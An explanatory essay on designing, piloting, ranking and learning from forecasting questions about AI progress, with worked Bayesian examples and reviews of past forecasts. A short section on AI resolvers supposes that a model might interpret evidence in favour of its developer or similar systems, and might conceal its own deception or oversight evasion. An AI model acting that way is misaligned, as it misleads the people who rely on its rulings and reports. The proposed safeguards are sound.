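Random timing is the average score for an hour picked at random from the window. It is above zero because prices are always moving, and a move in either direction counts as information. The hindsight ceiling uses the moment with the highest score in each window. No writer could reach it, because some of the price moves behind those scores were noise or news that nobody could have foreseen.

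For a market at 50%, the best model's score is equivalent to a move of about 7 percentage points, compared with about 5 for random timing and about 21 for the ceiling. Only the top three models did significantly better than random timing, and the researchers didn't adjust that test for comparing eight models.

GPT-3.5 Turbo, by far the oldest of the three OpenAI and Google models in the table, wrote resolvable questions slightly more often than GPT-5.4 or Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, but its questions were hardly more informative than a random hour. A writer who screens a model's drafts only for clear resolution criteria will therefore keep many uninformative ones.

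The scores seem to measure something real. Their correlation with the Epoch Capabilities Index was 0.90 across the eight models. With the answers to Claude Opus 4.6's questions, three other models improved their average Brier score on the markets from 0.198 to 0.176.

The method has several weaknesses. Other news may arrive on the day an indicator resolves, and the score can't separate the two effects. The resolver also makes some errors, as it agreed with human checkers on both the answer and the date in 92.6% of sampled cases. If a month passes without an expected event, the resulting "no" probably scores too low, because traders lower the price a little each day and the final 48 hours capture only a small part of the change.

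The eight models are also older than today's best, because the markets had already resolved and a newer model might have learned the outcomes in training. Dai and colleagues suggest a live version, which would avoid this problem. They also removed a few markets that depended on AI leaderboards because their resolver had trouble getting the data, so the results provide little evidence about questions on AI progress.

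Since nearly identical questions from different models usually had different thresholds, a model's idea may be worth keeping even if its number isn't.

### Piloting a draft in several wordings

Writers can also use AI forecasters to test a draft question before publishing it. According to Alexander, the best AI forecasters now equal or beat top humans on ordinary forecasting questions. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, although the human forecasts dated from 2024. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compared ten of Metaculus' professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. The professionals' lead had shrunk from 20 points per question a year earlier to 0.26, which is far too small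 to distinguish from luck.

These results may overstate how well a model will do on an unpublished draft, which has no market price to copy. Many of ForecastBench's questions come from prediction markets, and models can see the market price. Good Judgment, which sells human forecasts, reports in *Not So Fast* that forecasts from GPT-4.5, an older model, had a 0.994 correlation with the prices it was shown. Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, found that none of 527 forecasters on ForecastBench, human or AI, had demonstrably beaten the market prices by August. This is less of a concern with Metaculus' comparison, because Metaculus staff write the questions for it.

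A pilot can be useful even if its forecasts are only roughly right, because the writer mostly cares about the differences between versions. Suppose the imaginary forecaster gives four versions of the replication question to an AI forecaster, with ten separate runs for each. The results are invented:

| Version | Median forecast |
|---|---|
| Original criteria, which annul the question if nobody runs a test | 48% |
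| The same criteria in different words | 46% |
| Agents must come within 1% of each paper's main result, instead of 5% | 21% |
| The question resolves No if nobody runs a test | 30% |

The second version is a control. It should get the same forecast as the first, so the two-point gap shows roughly how much wording alone matters. The third shows that the margin of error, which she might have chosen in a hurry, has a large effect on the forecast. The fourth can be used to estimate how likely the question is to be annulled. If the agents have a 48% chance of passing when a test takes place, and there is a 30% chance that a test takes place and they pass it, the chance of a test is 0.30 / 0.48, or about 63%. That leaves about a 37% chance that the question is annulled, so she might want to find a more reliable tester before publishing.

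*AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of Metaculus' experiments with bots, reports that in autumn 2025 the makers of the better bots spent about $1.40 per question and the makers of weaker bots spent about $0.50. At those prices, the 40 runs would cost between $20 and $56.

The reasons behind the forecasts are often more useful than the numbers. If three of the ten runs take "leading papers" to mean the most cited ones, human readers may do the same. Karkar and Chopra (2025), in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, found that models' accuracy varied sharply with the subject and the framing, and that giving them news articles made some forecasts worse, partly because the models trusted rumours too much and drifted from the definitions of terms. Bots also sometimes mistake an open question for a resolved one and give an almost certain answer.

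Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, tested models on series that grow faster than linearly and might suddenly change course, such as epidemics. More capable models gave worse probability distributions, and scores on yes-or-no questions can hide this problem. METR's time horizons and AI companies' revenue have grown similarly, and both AI and human forecasters have tended to underestimate AI progress. For quantities like these, question writers therefore shouldn't rely only on a pilot to set the highest threshold.

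### Buying conditional forecasts in bulk

AI forecasters can also estimate a question's value of information (VOI) before it is published. Estimating it for an indicator C takes three forecasts, P(C), P(U|C) and P(U|not C), so 50 candidates require 150 forecasts, plus one for P(U). At $0.50 to $1.40 per forecast, that would cost between $75 and $211. A human rater working at the pace of the conditional-trees study would need almost 17 hours.

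Several companies already sell conditional forecasts. According to FutureSearch's guide for customers, *Forecast Conditional Scenarios*, learning that a condition does not affect the outcome is a real finding. The guide recommends a different tool for conditions the customer controls, such as a project's funding, because those raise a causal question.

The quality of the forecasts is not yet clear. Alexander reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems around late 2025 and found that they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The systems seemed not to fully understand what a conditional question was. Experts Alexander spoke to in November 2026 thought models were improving gradually but were still worse than top superforecasters. The institute expected results from a new benchmark within a few months.

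CruxBench provides some indirect evidence. The three models whose forecasts improved used the answer to one question to update their forecast of another, which is much of what a conditional forecast involves. But they were given only the actual answer, and VOI depends on the forecasts under both possible answers.

Language models can also give inconsistent probabilities. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked models for the probabilities of related events in stock-market data, then calculated how much money someone could make for certain by betting against the answers. This amount would be zero if the answers were consistent. The models were substantially inconsistent, and irrelevant details in the prompt could make this ten times worse. Consistency is also worth checking because, according to *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026), earlier research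 found that models with more consistent forecasts tended to be more accurate.

As with a human expert's numbers, the writer should settle on one P(U) that fits the model's other answers before calculating VOI.

Random variation in the model's estimates causes a different error by making useless questions look informative. Suppose C has a 50% chance and nothing to do with U, but the model happens to put U at 45% if C happens and 35% if it doesn't. The calculated VOI is about 0.008 bits, though the true value is zero. Averaging many runs reduces this effect. The writer can also score a few irrelevant conditions, such as whether next July will be unusually wet in Lisbon. Indicators that score no higher than these shouldn't be on the shortlist. The irrelevant conditions serve the same purpose as random timing in CruxBench.

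Given these problems, bulk forecasts seem good enough for discarding the weakest half of a long list, but not for choosing among the top five. To choose among those, the writer should ask a few people who disagree about U.

### What to leave to the model and what to keep

| Step | The model | The person |
|---|---|---|
| Ultimate question | Suggests clearer wording | Decides what she wants to know, and why |
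| Candidates | Proposes many, from papers, news and interview notes | Interviews experts and reads the rejected ideas |
| Criteria | Drafts rules, borderline cases and several thresholds | Chooses the threshold and opens the source to see that it publishes the figure |
| Screening | Looks for duplicates and loopholes, and pilots wordings | Reads the reasons behind surprising forecasts |
| Ranking | Estimates VOI for the whole list | Compares the best few with experts' own numbers |
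| Resolution | Collects evidence and proposes an answer | Makes the ruling |

Interviewing people is still worthwhile because models tend to write similar questions. In CruxBench, questions from different models about the same market had an average similarity of 0.75 on a standard measure of similarity in meaning, where 1 is identical. Asking five models instead of one may therefore add less variety than interviewing one person with an unusual view.

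A person can't check every answer in a very large set. Checking all 1,499 of FutureSearch's questions would take about 325 hours, while checking the 131 disputed questions and a random 100 of the others would take about 50 hours. The person should also check any "no" answer about an obscure event, even if the agents agree, because the agents may all have run the same failed search.

### When AI systems judge questions about AI

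There is an additional problem if the question is about AI. A model might interpret unclear evidence in favour of the company that trained it, or of systems like itself. Even if it doesn't, people who lose points or money because of its ruling will have reason to suspect it. The writer could reduce the conflict with a few rules:

- The resolver must not come from a company whose products the question covers, or be the model that wrote the question.
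- The criteria name the resolver's exact version and include its instructions, so that an update can't change the answer.
- At least two developers' models look for evidence, and one of them has to argue for the less likely answer.
- A named person without a stake in the outcome makes the final ruling and publishes the evidence.

The first rule may be hard to follow for a question about "any leading AI system", since every model good enough to resolve it would come from a company with a stake in the answer. In that case, a person should resolve the question from the start and use models only to find documents. The same applies to questions about whether AI systems deceive people or evade oversight, because if they do, an AI system's report that it found no evidence is much less reliable.

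The imaginary forecaster will face this problem when her seven judges vote in January 2029. If AI can do nearly all AI research by then, it will probably be better than the judges at assessing the evidence, and they will be tempted to ask it for the answer. They could let models summarise the evidence for each side, provided that every judge reads the main sources and explains their vote in their own words. Otherwise, if all seven consulted the same model, their votes would in effect repeat its answer.

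## Learning from a resolved question

Once a question resolves, the forecaster has to decide how much the answer should change her mind. If she is weighing two scenarios, A and B, Bayes' rule gives her the new odds:

New odds of A against B = old odds × P(outcome | A) / P(outcome | B)

The fraction is the likelihood ratio. It depends only on how likely the outcome was under each scenario, not on how impressive it looks.

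Suppose that in June 2026 the imaginary forecaster gave a 40% chance to acceleration, in which AI is already speeding up its own development, and 60% to steady progress. She had also forecast whether anyone would release a verified solution to a Millennium Prize Problem, with an essential step found by AI, before 2027. She put the chance at 12% under acceleration and 3% under steady progress. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof in September made the answer yes:

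- Old odds: 40/60 = 0.67
- Likelihood ratio: 0.12/0.03 = 4
- New odds: 0.67 × 4 = 2.67
- New probability of acceleration: 2.67/3.67 = 73%

If the year had ended without a solution, the ratio would have been 0.88/0.97, or 0.91, and she would have dropped only to 38%.

In July, several AI systems had earned perfect scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. The result was remarkable, but by June she had expected it in either scenario, giving it a 97% chance under acceleration and 92% under steady progress. The ratio of those chances was 1.05, which would have raised her probability of acceleration from 40% to 41%.

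A complete surprise can be just as uninformative. If she had given the Navier–Stokes proof a 2% chance under both scenarios, the ratio would have been 1 and her odds wouldn't have changed. But she should then ask whether she had left out a scenario. If she had reserved 5% for "something I haven't thought of" and given the proof a 40% chance in that case, the proof would have raised that 5% to 51%.

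### The 2022 tournament

In 2022, 169 experts and superforecasters took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament on threats to humanity. By 2025, 38 of its 172 questions had known outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what happened in AI:

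| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Bayes' rule can also compare forecasters. Someone who had trusted the two groups equally could divide the experts' probability for each outcome by the superforecasters' and multiply the four ratios, which gives odds of about 65 to 1 in favour of the experts' view of AI. But this treats the outcomes as independent, and the same rapid improvement in language models probably led to all four. Counting them as a single surprise, with the groups' average probabilities of 24.6% and 9.7%, gives odds of about 2.5 to 1. The right figure is probably much closer to 2.5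 than to 65.

The participants weren't pessimistic about technology in general, since they overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air in 2024. The median superforecaster predicted 0.32 million tonnes and the median expert 0.60 million, but the true figure was 0.01 million. Across all the resolved questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and individual participants did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend.

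The tournament also tested whether accuracy on short-term questions could show whose views of long-term risk to trust. The correlations were all close to zero, so the experts' better record on AI benchmarks is weak evidence that they are right about extinction.

### The 2025 survey

The website AI Digest asked 421 people to forecast AI progress in 2025. They were unusually bullish, since half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. These are the median forecasts and the results, as Epoch AI reported them:

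| Measure | At the start | Forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (1 = human experts) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's biggest problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

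The forecasters also gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its official risk level for cybersecurity, 65% for AI acting autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. Those forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by saying 50% each time. However, three related questions are too few to show much.

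Some people also gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. Averaged over the seven measures in the table, 77% of these ranges contained it. People were roughly as confident as they should have been about benchmarks such as SWE-bench Verified, where 87% of the ranges contained the answer, but they were much too confident about revenue, where only 58% did.

### Forecasts from LEAP

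The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel asked about later dates, and AI has already passed or nearly reached several of its forecasts:

| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | 32% from one panelist, higher than most | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), 2026 | 14% (median expert) | 33% around the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours (experts), 3.5 (superforecasters), 3 (public) | 3 hours 6 minutes by 8 May 2026 |
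| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $105 billion by August 2026 |

The FrontierMath forecast and the superforecasters' revenue figure come from Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). The $105 billion figure comes from Epoch AI's *An update on AI’s most important number* (2026). LiveCodeBench Pro is a test of difficult programming problems. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert didn't expect a score of 33% until the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached it soon after the survey closed.

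Todd, who made the 32% forecast, was unsure in early 2025 whether AI would keep improving at the faster pace it had reached in 2024 or return to its earlier, slower pace. Todd's forecasts were often halfway between the two trends, which is a reasonable hedge for a single number. But neither trend predicts the halfway point, so each result should move the forecaster towards one of them. In 2025 the results mostly supported the faster trend.

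Each year on LessWrong, jessicata collects public predictions about AI, and those about 2025 mostly overestimated progress. One person gave a 60% chance that OpenAI's "o-series" models would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. People who expect dramatic progress soon are more likely to make predictions that others notice, so this list is a poor guide to what most forecasters believed. Todd found that company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and that things they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

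### Famous mathematics problems

In December 2024, a survey asked more than 1,000 AI researchers when AI would solve an unsolved mathematics problem such as a Millennium problem. Todd reports a median answer of about 2054. In summer 2026, according to Alexander, top human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem that year. OpenAI's agents solved Navier–Stokes in September. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Claude helped find, followed in November.

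Forecasters had been less sceptical about whether AI would eventually solve a Millennium Prize Problem. The Metaculus question *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (isinlor, 2020) has no deadline and depends only on whether AI or people solve the next problem. Its forecast was 38% in November 2025. Many people who thought AI had a good chance of solving the next problem apparently expected the solution to be years away, so the mistake was mostly about timing.

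Little in spring 2026 suggested that AI would solve hundreds of open problems by October. Metaculus' *How many problems solved by AI will the official FrontierMath Open Problems* asked how many of the unsolved problems on a list AI would have solved by 1 May. Forecasters gave about a 37% chance to two or more, and the answer was one or none. The question resolved correctly, but anyone who took the answer as a sign of slow progress would have revised their forecasts in the wrong direction.

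Events given a 5% chance should happen about one time in twenty, so a single such event doesn't show that the forecast was wrong. But the other forecasts of mathematical ability were mostly too low, which suggests this one may have been too. The result favors a forecaster who gave a 30% chance to a solution in 2026 over one who gave 5% by a ratio of 6 to 1.

### High scores in an ordinary economy

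Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effects on GDP or total employment by now, and there haven't been any. This is consistent with the benchmark and revenue results because the three kinds of question measure different things. Benchmarks show what AI can do on well-specified tasks, and revenue shows what customers will pay for. GDP and employment show how far the rest of the economy has changed, which also depends on how quickly businesses reorganise and what people do with the time they save.

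Revenue of $105 billion is also only about a third of 1% of US GDP, which is more than $30 trillion a year, and some of that revenue comes from abroad. Revenue could double again and still be hard to see in the national accounts.

An ordinary economy in 2026 is weak evidence about where AI is heading, because nearly everyone expected one. In the economic survey by Karger and colleagues, the median economist, AI expert and superforecaster all expected large advances in AI by 2030 but annual economic growth of only 2.5%, compared with official and private forecasts of about 2%. If AI progress was rapid, they expected growth to rise only to around 4% by 2050, and the share of adults in the labour force to fall from 62% to 55%, with AI causing about half of that fall.

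The same survey found that experts disagreed about the economy mainly because they disagreed about what very capable AI would do to it, and less because they disagreed about how fast AI would improve. Another record score would therefore do little to settle their argument. Next year's growth figure wouldn't help much either, because growth varies too much from year to year. Suppose one forecast is 2.5% and another is 3%, with a usual error of 1.5 percentage points. If growth is 3%, the likelihood ratio in favour of the second forecast is only 1.06.

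Questions between these extremes are probably more useful. One example is the share of work tasks that people do with AI. Most LEAP forecasters expected 4% by the end of 2025, and Todd gives the result as 5.7%. Another example is whether AI can finish an ordinary project that nobody has simplified for it. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reviews ten forecasts that the blog's writer made in January. One gave AI about an 80% chance of being able to organise a child's birthday party for around 20 guests by the end of the year. In August, AI was already proving new theorems, but the writer still couldn't find a clear case of it organising such a party. If that gap persists, it would help to explain why high scores have changed the economy so little.

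### Four explanations of a miss

A forecast can miss for reasons that have nothing to do with the pace of AI. Before changing her view of U, the forecaster should look for evidence of each:

| Explanation | Evidence for it |
|---|---|
| The world moved faster than people believed | Unrelated measures also beat their forecasts, and forecasters started from correct figures |
| The measure was easier than it looked | The same AI systems do much worse on a new test of the same skill |
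| The criteria caught something unintended | The answer changes when someone applies the question's stated intent |
| Forecasters misread the question | Their written reasons describe a different question |

The revenue forecast for 2025 shows why she should check all four. The median forecast of $16 billion is close to the roughly $15.4 billion that the companies would have taken in over the whole year if their revenue grew steadily. Despite this match, the forecasters' explanations give little evidence that they forecast the year's total instead of the annualised figure the survey wanted. Of the 33 explanations Epoch AI read, nine clearly referred to annualised revenue, two to the full year, and the rest were vague. The survey's starting figure was also annualised, so anyone who multiplied it by an expected growth rate would have answered the right question by default.

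The outdated starting figure probably mattered more. The median forecast implied that revenue would grow 3.4-fold from $4.7 billion. The same growth from the correct figure of $6.4 billion would have given $21.8 billion. The forecast was too low by a factor of 1.9, and the starting figure can account for a factor of 1.36, or about half of the miss in proportional terms. The rest came from growth that people hadn't expected. Rapid growth continued in 2026, with the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rising from $30 billion to $105 billion by August, so the growth in 2025 doesn't look like a fluke.

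FrontierMath is a better candidate for a measure that was easier than it looked. A contributor to the test recalls in *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) that at its launch people expected AI to score no more than 5% for years. Within months the scores were 10 to 25%. AI can guess some of the answers from an informal argument, without the full reasoning the problem's author had in mind. Todd had expected a gap between problems with known answers and those that need new ideas. But AI went on to solve open problems, where there was no known answer to guess and a computer could check the whole proof. That makes it much more likely that the high scores reflected real ability.

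The LiveCodeBench Pro result needs more caution because the hard set had only 15 problems, as a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's article pointed out. GPT-5.2's 33% means it solved five, while the median forecast of 14% corresponds to about two. Four earlier models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones. The forecast was still too low, but three extra problems are weak evidence for a view of AI research as a whole. Todd gives 53% for the end of 2025, perhaps for a different set of the benchmark's problems, which is another reason to check the version before calculating a forecast's error.

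A question sometimes resolves No even though the event it was meant to track has happened. LEAP asked for the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium problem by 2027, 2030 and 2040. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explains that "solved" meant recognised by the Clay Mathematics Institute, whose rules require a two-year wait after publication. He therefore gave 2% for 2027. The answer will almost certainly be No, although AI solved such a problem in 2026. Mayland will get an excellent score because he read the rules, but the No will not be evidence of slow progress.

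The experts gave 10% for 2027, according to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025). The waiting period made a yes nearly impossible, so many of them had probably missed that rule and were forecasting when AI would find a proof. Their score will make them look too optimistic about AI, but they were too pessimistic on the question they seem to have had in mind. The criteria also affect how far off the top forecasters' 5% for 2026 was. It would have been too high if the question had required a prize.

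Written reasons can reveal other causes too. Mayland gave 40% for 2030, twice the median expert's 20%, mainly because the head of Google DeepMind had said in early 2025 that a solution might be a year and a half away. Some panelists may never have seen that statement. On Cybench, several forecasters in the 2025 survey expected developers to withhold high scores that would make their models look dangerous. Their mistake was partly about what companies would disclose, so they have less reason to change their view of AI's abilities.

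Daily Baltic reports that the computing and electricity for the Navier–Stokes proof cost an estimated $10 million or more. Forecasting when AI will solve a famous problem can also mean forecasting whether a company will spend that much on the attempt.

### Recording the update in advance

It is best to choose the likelihood ratio before the answer is known. By October 2026, many people could easily have convinced themselves that they had always thought a Millennium proof was likely. The forecaster can protect herself by keeping a short record for each indicator question:

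*Replication question, recorded in January 2027. P(U) now: 40%. If yes: 60%. If no: 20%. Main reason: replicating papers requires most of the skills that research does. I will give the answer less weight if the agents had seen the original code. Other news that could move me: a large cut in computing budgets, or an outside estimate of the research speed-up.*

Suppose the question resolves yes and she now puts U at 45% instead of 60%. Her record implied a likelihood ratio of 2.25, but going from 40% to 45% implies a ratio of only 1.23. To explain the difference, other news would have to count against U by a ratio of about 1.8. If she can name news that strong, 45% may be right. If she can't, she has either changed her mind about what the test measures, which she should write down, or failed to update enough.

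People can also update too much. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 model scored 24% on FrontierMath, already above the median forecast that people had made for the end of 2025, according to *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far*. Epoch AI found that forecasts made before o3 were about 30 percentage points too low, while those made afterwards were about 10 points too high. The median across both groups was 40%, which turned out almost exactly right. The later forecasts may have been too high partly because the 24% was OpenAI's own measurement. Epoch AI's highest score for o3 was 18.7%. Forecasters could have recorded in advance how much less weight they would give a developer's own figure.

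Planned Obsolescence made a similar adjustment after the fact. AI was reaching the milestones in the January forecasts 30 to 50% faster than predicted, but the blog didn't automatically raise the chance of more extreme events, because the tasks had been chosen partly for being easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI. This is a good reason for caution, but it was just as true in January, and writing it down then would have made it more convincing in August.

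A plan for interpreting a question's result is better than none, even if it has no numbers. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting political events. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* sets out what each result would mean. If AI levels off at the best human standard, Kapoor and Narayanan may also be right about persuasion and research. If it goes far beyond that standard, people should expect the same in other skills. The post's author expects a decisive answer within two years. To be checkable, the plan would also need to specify how far above human forecasters counts as "far beyond" and how much each answer would change the probability of superhuman research.

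LEAP shows the problem with not recording such a plan. Its panelists rated how important AI would be by 2040, first in mid-2025 and again in spring 2026, on a ten-point scale where 8 is comparable to electricity and 9 to agriculture. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that, among those who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Between the two surveys, AI progress had exceeded several of the panel's forecasts. The superforecasters' average rose about twice as much as the experts', but we can't tell which group changed its ratings by the right amount, because the panelists hadn't said beforehand what those results would mean for 2040.

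With a few years of records, the forecaster can also check whether her updates tend to go in one direction. Her current probability should match the probability she expects to hold later, on average, so over many unrelated questions her increases and decreases should roughly cancel out. If nearly every answer makes her expect faster progress, she probably started too low. Alexander writes that top forecasters have underestimated AI every year, though some experts don't think this shows a problem with the forecasters' methods. A single surge in AI can cause dozens of misses, so a long list of misses may reflect only two or three independent mistakes. But if she expects next year's results to show faster progress than she has forecast, she should raise her forecasts now.
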